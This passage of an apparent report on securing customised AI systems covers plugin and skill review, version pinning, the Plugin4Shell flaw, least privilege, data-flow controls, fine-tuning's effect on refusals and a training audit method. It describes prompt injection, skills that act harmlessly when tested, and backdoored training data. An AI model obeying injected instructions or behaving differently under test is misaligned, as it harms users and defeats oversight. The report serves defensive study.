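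In most of the real attacks that the monitor missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. This is a serious limitation because a user's agent may run on a different model that does follow the instruction. Other skills did nothing because they needed an account or a server that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. A skill can also be written to check whether it is being tested and, if so, do nothing harmful. The researchers suggest building a test agent that follows every instruction, but they don't expect any such test to catch everything.

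The figures for real skills cover only the 622 of 703 skills in the collection whose harmful effect the team could reproduce on a single Linux machine. The synthetic test left out attacks that deceive the user, such as the main ClawHub campaign. The false positive rate is based on three false alarms in 150 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

As with audits of fine-tuning jobs, most alarms would be false. Suppose 24 of 10,000 skills are malicious, a rate based on the January count of GitHub projects. SkillDetonate would catch about 21 of them and flag about 200 harmless skills, so roughly one alarm in ten would be real. Testing all 10,000 would take one machine nearly 18 days. A large marketplace can manage that, but it would also need people to check the 220 or so alarms.

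### Pinning the reviewed version

A review covers one version of a component. The author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, can publish a new version at any time. Pinning the component to the reviewed version is meant to stop a new one from replacing it without another review.

A plugin marketplace is often just a catalogue whose entries point to the repositories where authors keep their code. Git, the software behind most of these repositories, identifies each saved version by a 40-character hash of its contents. A marketplace can put the hash of the reviewed version in its catalogue, and the agent should then install a plugin only if

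hash of the version received = hash of the version reviewed

Plugin marketplaces can pin their entries to a specific version, but don't have to. Red Hat (2026) describes plugins for coding agents as having no pinning or hash checks, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. This is probably true only of marketplaces that don't pin their entries, since some do.

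Pinning also delays repairs, because a pinned plugin keeps its known flaws until someone reviews the next version and moves the pin. But waiting a day before accepting any new version could have kept the tampered Claude Code extension off a developer's machine, since Cursor's marketplace distributed it for about 11 hours. The bank could wait a day before accepting routine updates and review urgent security fixes straight away.

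### The Plugin4Shell flaw

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents had not been enforcing plugin pins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be enforced. That code would run with all the user's permissions.

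Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the substituted code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any action on their part.

The attacker did need control of the repository, either as the plugin's original author or by taking it over. AIR had already reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents used. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, and says its customers were not affected, so it gains from alarm about other marketplaces. But two of the four vendors changed their products after its report, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

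AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked their public pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | State at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the version received | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub pointed to protections on its own platform | No fix found |
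| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | Existing copies remain vulnerable |

GitHub's hosting service blocks the technique, but the researchers say Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. A company that uses Copilot could therefore reduce its exposure by allowing only plugins hosted on GitHub. Google advises users of Gemini CLI to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use the same pinning system.

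The fixes were easy to overlook. Digital Matters found no mention of the flaw in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, although the Codex release notes list the new check. As of 18 September, no vendor had published an advisory and the flaw had no entry in the standard public catalogue. A company that updates only when it sees a security notice might still be running an old version.

A marketplace can't fully fix this kind of flaw, because the agent does the fetching. The agent has to compare what it fetched with the pin and stop if they differ.

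### Content that changes outside the package

Even a pin that works perfectly freezes only the files in the package. The company AIR demonstrated this limit in June 2026. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR published a test skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code, and every scanner that AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it as safe. But the skill sent agents to a web page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the scans.

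By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. It was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. An attacker in the same position could have given those agents any instruction.

The skill's own files didn't have to change, so they would still have matched a pinned version. A sandbox test before the switch would also have found nothing. A marketplace could require authors to include all instructions in the package, where reviewers can read them and pinning can fix them. This would be a drawback for honest authors, because many skills link to outside documentation so that the agent always reads the current version.

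The same weakness is worse in remote tool servers. The host can record a hash of each tool's description and require approval again if the description changes, but it can't pin the code, because the code runs on someone else's machine.

### Least privilege

Some hostile components will get past review and version pinning, and a benign component can still pass on instructions from an untrusted third party. Run-time controls limit the damage in both cases. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions it needs.

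The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes the risk of giving tools more access than they need. Users of a tool server for GitHub gave it access to all their repositories, public and private. A malicious or compromised tool could then read confidential code from a private repository and publish it in a public one. A user who needed help with one public project could have prevented this by granting access only to that project.

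The bank can divide access in a similar way. Its account plugin should be able to read the logged-in customer's balance and payments, but not move money. The appointments plugin needs only a branch, a date and a time. If its booking form has no free-text field, a tricked model has almost nowhere to put account details.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a coding agent because its work may involve any file in a project. Red Hat points out that every part of a plugin inherits the user's full permissions. A skill may run a command that calls a script that contacts a tool server, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

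### Isolation

The operating system restricts which files and network addresses an isolated component can reach, whatever the model outputs. The NSA recommends running each tool in its own sandbox and explicitly denying it access to any files and networks it doesn't need. It also recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that permits only listed destinations.

How well a skill is isolated depends as much on the product running it as on the skill itself. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional limits on file and network access. The researchers also note that skill authors don't have to declare what access a skill needs, so even with better sandboxes, neither a user nor an auditor could tell whether its limits are too loose.

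The retired ChatGPT plugins could make only the requests listed in a specification that OpenAI had reviewed, and their code ran on the plugin maker's servers. Li, Wu and colleagues rate them as safer than skills on every security property they compared. But writing a plugin took programming expertise, and few developers or users adopted them. Anyone who can write instructions can make a skill, which helps explain why the format spread quickly and why reviewers have so little to check a skill against.

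### Asking the user

Many products ask the user to approve an agent's actions, but this safeguard can fail if they ask too rarely. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers used a skill to run working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. The NSA also warns that tool servers can often gain new abilities after approval without the user being notified.

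An agent that asks permission for every action can cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. If a developer's agent asked for permission 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 were hostile, the developer would see a hostile request about once every 100 working days. Few people would still be reading carefully after thousands of harmless requests.

Isolation can reduce the number of approval requests a user sees. If an agent works in a sandbox with no network access and a copy of the files, the product can let it edit and run code freely. The product then needs to ask only before actions that reach outside the sandbox or are irreversible, such as sending data, making a payment or deleting the original files. Each request should show the real recipient and everything the agent is about to send, which Cursor's confirmation box failed to do in the 2025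 tool-poisoning demonstration.

### Controlling what data may trigger

Least privilege doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. Another group of designs tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts which actions that data can trigger. One of them, CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), works out the sequence of actions from the user's request alone. Outside text can supply values for those actions but can't add new actions.

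Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to summarise last week's payments and book a branch appointment for Tuesday. The software sets a fixed two-step plan before the model reads any payments. If a stranger's payment reference contains an instruction to book something else, that text can appear in the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan.

The second protection is a label on each value that lists who may receive it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the call if the recipient isn't on the list. A value made from two others can go only to recipients allowed for both:

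readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

For example, the customer and the bank may see the balance, while the customer, the bank and the appointments company may see the appointment time. A note that combines the two can go only to the customer and the bank. The software blocks any call by the model that would put that note in the booking form, whatever prompted the call.

SkillDetonate's markers apply much the same idea to testing. Lee and colleagues set a simpler rule of this type by limiting what outside companies' tools could receive in a web session.

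Some legitimate tasks fail under this design. For example, a customer might forward a letter from the branch and ask the assistant to follow its instructions. The design forbids outside text from determining the next action, so the assistant must refuse or ask the customer to approve each step. Strict labels can also block a harmless note because it mentions one private detail. Someone has to write the rules for every tool, and loosening them to let more work through brings back the risk.

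Like other rules that software enforces outside the model, these designs can't stop the assistant from repeating a false fraud number.

### What the US guidance and Agent Plugins 1.0 require

NSA published its guidance on the Model Context Protocol in May 2026. It describes a protocol that spread faster than its security developed and that leaves even checking a user's identity optional. The document makes recommendations and binds nobody. Several concern the controls above, but it also advises organisations to:

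- choose tool servers that someone still maintains, and run them locally where possible
- treat the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next step
- sign messages, with an expiry time so that nobody can reuse them
- log each tool call with its exact parameters
- keep an inventory of servers, versions and known flaws, and scan the network for servers that nobody authorised

Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, is a technical standard for packaging skills and tool servers in one folder that works in several products, including ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as GitHub's partners, with Google joining as a core maintainer. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* explains that the format leaves installation, distribution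 and policy to each product.

The Agent Plugins specification's security rules are therefore narrow, although they are mandatory for any product that claims to follow it. Products must reject any file path that leads outside the plugin's folder. Connections to remote servers must be encrypted, and authors must not put passwords or keys in the configuration. A plugin that starts a local server must name a single program and list its arguments separately, rather than supply a line of text for a command interpreter to parse. A mistake in passing text to an interpreter caused the OpenCode sign-in flaw, though this rule doesn't cover sign-in addresses.

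| Control | NSA guidance | Agent Plugins 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Review before installation | Recommends the strictest available code audit | No rule |
| Pinning | Not mentioned; recommends tracking versions | No rule |
| Least privilege | Recommended | No general rule |
| User approval | Describes weak approval as a risk | Required only before sending a server's configured headers to a different site |
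| Isolation | Recommended for every tool | Restricts file paths in the package, but not what a running program can reach |
| Control of data flows | Recommends separate trust zones and filtered outgoing traffic | No general rule |

A product can follow the Agent Plugins standard in full and still install a plugin that nobody has reviewed, accept a changed version and run it with all the user's permissions. The version number isn't a reliable sign of change, because the plugin's author sets it and can leave it the same when the contents change. The standard doesn't cover lifecycle hooks, which are commands a plugin runs automatically, because its designers judged that products still differ too much for a common format. Each product's developer therefore decides when those commands may run.

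## Testing a customised system and deciding who answers for it

Someone has to test the customised system as a whole, with its fine-tuning, plugins and system prompt in place. The provider's safety results are for its base model, tested with the provider's own prompts and settings. The deployer's customers use a model with different weights, instructions and tools, and the provider never tested that combination.

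A deployer that tests only a model's general ability or how well it does its job can miss security problems caused by fine-tuning. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity data made a model easier to attack, while its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training on harmless agent tasks made agents better at those tasks but also much more likely to carry out harmful ones.

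### Unstable safety scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores change when nothing important seems to have changed. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly, the general datasets from the 2023 experiments. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data and ran one further experiment, which gave them 150 models in total. They gave each model 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

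Fine-tuning on the two datasets raised that share substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. The scores varied most among Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the researchers retested the same saved model, generally more so after fine-tuning than before. One model scolded the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

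If a developer adds a defence, retrains once and sees the score fall from 0.82 to 0.73, the drop might be due to chance. Chance might also explain results in research that trains each defended model only once, as Zloczower and colleagues did.

The training data seems to matter more than training itself. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions made it only slightly less safe. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average score but had no clear effect on Mistral. A deployer should therefore test with the settings its customers will get.

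These results came from small models and a single English benchmark. A larger commercial service gave the opposite result, as GPT-4o mini (2024) fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark questions were about it. A deployer planning similar tests should ask its provider first.

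### Resistance to prompt injection

Fine-tuning can also make a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions that an outsider has placed in the text it reads. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) scored seven open models' resistance to prompt injection from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure), before and after training on cybersecurity data. All seven scores fell. Phi 3 Mini's fell least, from 0.88 to 0.40, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell most, from 0.95 to 0.15. The training data deliberately resembled malicious material, so training on a bank's support conversations, for example, might do less damage.

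Training a model for a single narrow task may even help it resist prompt injection. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested models trained this way with a method called JATMO. Attacks succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and about four to ten times less often against the JATMO models. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The models that did their tasks best were easier to attack.

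A separate filter needs the same care if anyone retrains it. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of guard models (models used as safety filters), fine-tuning on harmless data raised the overall attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%.

### What the bank must test again

Suppose the bank replaces its appointments plugin with another company's and retrains its model on new chat logs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends running a stable set of safety, privacy, jailbreak and task tests after any fine-tuning, and notes that no reliable certificate shows that a model is still safe afterwards.

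The bank can keep an old test result only if nothing the result depends on has changed. Retraining changes the weights that produce every reply. The new plugin also affects more than appointments, because its description enters the model's context in every conversation.

| Test | After the plugin change | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests while helping fraud victims | Repeat | Repeat |
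| Following the bank's rules when a customer's request conflicts with them | Repeat | Repeat |
| Ignoring instructions in payment references | Repeat | Repeat |
| Choosing the right tool and sending it only the necessary details | Repeat | Repeat |
| Review of the appointments plugin's code, description and permissions | Repeat | Keep |
| Check of the training file for wrong answers and private data | Keep | Repeat |
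| Account plugin's login check and read-only access | Keep | Keep |
| Separate filter's verdicts on a fixed set of requests and replies | Keep | Keep |

The bank should also run the filter on fresh replies, because the retrained model may write harmful ones that the old test set didn't include.

The bank should also make the two changes one at a time. If the old model works with the new plugin and the retrained model fails with it, the retraining is the likely cause, though the bank should also try the retrained model with the old plugin to make sure. The tests must use the exact saved model that customers will get, since another copy trained on the same file can score differently.

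Each test also needs enough runs. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 300 correct answers about the fraud number, the rate could be as high as 1%. If 120 customers a day ask for the number, about one a day could get a wrong one.

### A record that leads back to the fault

When a customer does get a wrong answer, the bank needs to know which layer produced it. For each reply, its logs should keep:

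| Record | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| ID of the tuned model, version of the base model, hash of the training file | Something the model learned in training |
| System prompt, or the hash of an archived copy | The bank's own instructions |
| Version of each plugin and the text of its description | A plugin author's instructions |
| Every tool call and its result | Wrong data, or a stranger's text |
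| Time and generation settings | An unusual setting, or a change by the provider |
| The model's original reply, the filter's verdict and the text the customer saw | Software that altered the reply |

If the system gives out a false phone number for reporting fraud, the investigator first searches for that number in all the text the model was given. If it appears in a payment reference, a stranger probably put it there. If it appears nowhere, the investigator searches the training file, where the chat logs may contain an old number. Running the saved conversation again on the previous model would help to confirm that the number came from the training file, but this takes several runs because replies vary.

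The bank may not be able to see the provider's own instructions, which would leave a gap in this record. It also cannot replay the conversation once the provider retires the model. The logs contain customers' private messages, so the bank has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Checking which model the provider serves

A customer of a fine-tuning service gets a model's name and has to trust that it refers to the right model. A dishonest provider could train for one pass and charge for three, or serve a cheaper model. An employee could add backdoor examples to the training file and delete them afterwards.

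Customers can test for some of this themselves. One earlier method puts a harmless marker of the customer's own in the training data and looks for it in the finished model. According to Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, this catches only a provider that skipped the training altogether. They propose AFTUNE, which lets the customer audit the training without seeing the weights:

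1. Before any contract, the provider publishes a hash of its base model. The customer hashes its own training data.
2. During training, the provider divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, which is a sealed part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, repeats the calculation for those blocks and compares the results.

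One block's output is the next block's input, so the checks link together in a chain that starts from the base model and the customer's data. The provider has to send its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. If it has tampered with a share s of the blocks and the customer checks m at random, then

P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With 10% of the blocks altered, ten checks have about a 65% chance of finding one. AFTUNE can also audit individual replies. These are the costs for two open models, with ranges across different block sizes or storage settings:

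| Cost | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time to train all weights | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Extra time to train an adapter | 16–17% | 13–14% |
| Storage per 2,048 examples, all weights | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one training block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |
| Extra time per reply | 4–14% | 7–15% |

The figures for training all weights come from runs with a simple optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes. With AdamW, a more demanding optimiser, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33% at the same block size.

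Random checks are weak against small changes, such as the 25 poisoned examples that planted Lelle's backdoor, which could fit in a single block. A customer worried about added data should instead check every block where training data enters the model. With the default settings, a Llama job with 2,048 examples has 16 such blocks, and checking them all would take under 20 minutes on one machine. Direct tampering with the weights is harder to find. When an attacker altered 10% of the weights at one step, checking half of all the blocks caught the change only 50% of the time.

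An audit like this needs the provider's co-operation, and it shows only that the provider did the agreed training. If the bank's own file contained poisoned examples, the job would still pass the audit. Auditing replies also requires the provider to calculate with more precision than many models use, because ordinary rounding errors can otherwise hide an attack.

### Modified models under the EU AI Act

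The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model takes on those duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

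Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. The bank is retraining the same model, so the parameters cancel out:

share of original computation ≈ tokens in fine-tuning / tokens in original training

Suppose the bank trains for three passes on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the bank's training is one millionth of that. The bank would need about 333,000 times as much training to reach one third of the original.

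A business that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the bank's job takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so even the lower threshold is about 46,000 times higher. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

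Computation is a poor measure of lost safety, since fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The one-third rule is only indicative, so a dangerous modification that used little computation could in principle count as significant. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, namely above the one-third mark. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

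A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model poses systemic risks, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, interprets the guidelines to mean that when a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. An exception may apply if the customer puts the modified model on the market under its own name. For fine-tuning through a provider's service, the Commission says control of the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier, and the provider usually has that control.

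Under the Act's separate rules for finished products, a business like the bank may be the provider of its own AI system. The strictest of these rules cover high-risk systems. A business can take on a provider's duties by substantially modifying such a system or by giving an ordinary one a high-risk purpose, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An assistant that books appointments probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides who gets a loan could be. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 December 2027 as the deadline for systems classified as high-risk because of their use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and the division of responsibility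 between companies in June 2026.

### What contracts add

Contracts can assign responsibility where the law doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's policy makes the customer responsible. OpenAI's terms of service ban political campaigning, and the company applied the ban to the Canadian researchers' account even though they were running a safety test. Free and open-source licences are much less restrictive. To qualify for the Act's exemptions, a licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, although it may include proportionate safety restrictions.

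These terms mostly bind the customer. The bank would also want the provider to promise to give notice before changing its own layer of instructions, let the bank run safety tests, and provide access to old models during an investigation.

### Provider or deployer

The case for placing duties on providers is that only they can apply some safeguards. A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, test every finished model and run a separate filter alongside it, and an improvement to any of these safeguards protects all its customers. A small business may not know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites Williams and colleagues, who argue that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating downstream developers directly.

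The case for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the training data, plugins and permissions, and they know what the product is for. OpenAI or Google can't tell that a bank's phone number for reporting fraud is out of date. If providers had to answer for every customer's product, they might also stop offering customisation or restrict it to large customers. Stanford HAI urged policymakers in 2024 to concentrate on overseeing downstream use and sharing information, and to worry less about whether a model is open or closed.

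Dividing the duties according to who controls each layer fits the evidence better than giving them all to one party. Whoever can change a layer should test it after each change, keep a record and tell the others. On a hosted service, the provider should therefore check the tuned model's refusals, and the bank should test the whole assistant. If the bank downloads the weights and trains them itself, it should do both, because the provider can no longer see or test the result.

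The EU's one-third rule doesn't follow this division. The Commission says it gives duties to those who make large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect a model's systemic risk. But the provider can't inspect small modifications to a downloaded model either, and even a small one can remove the model's refusals.
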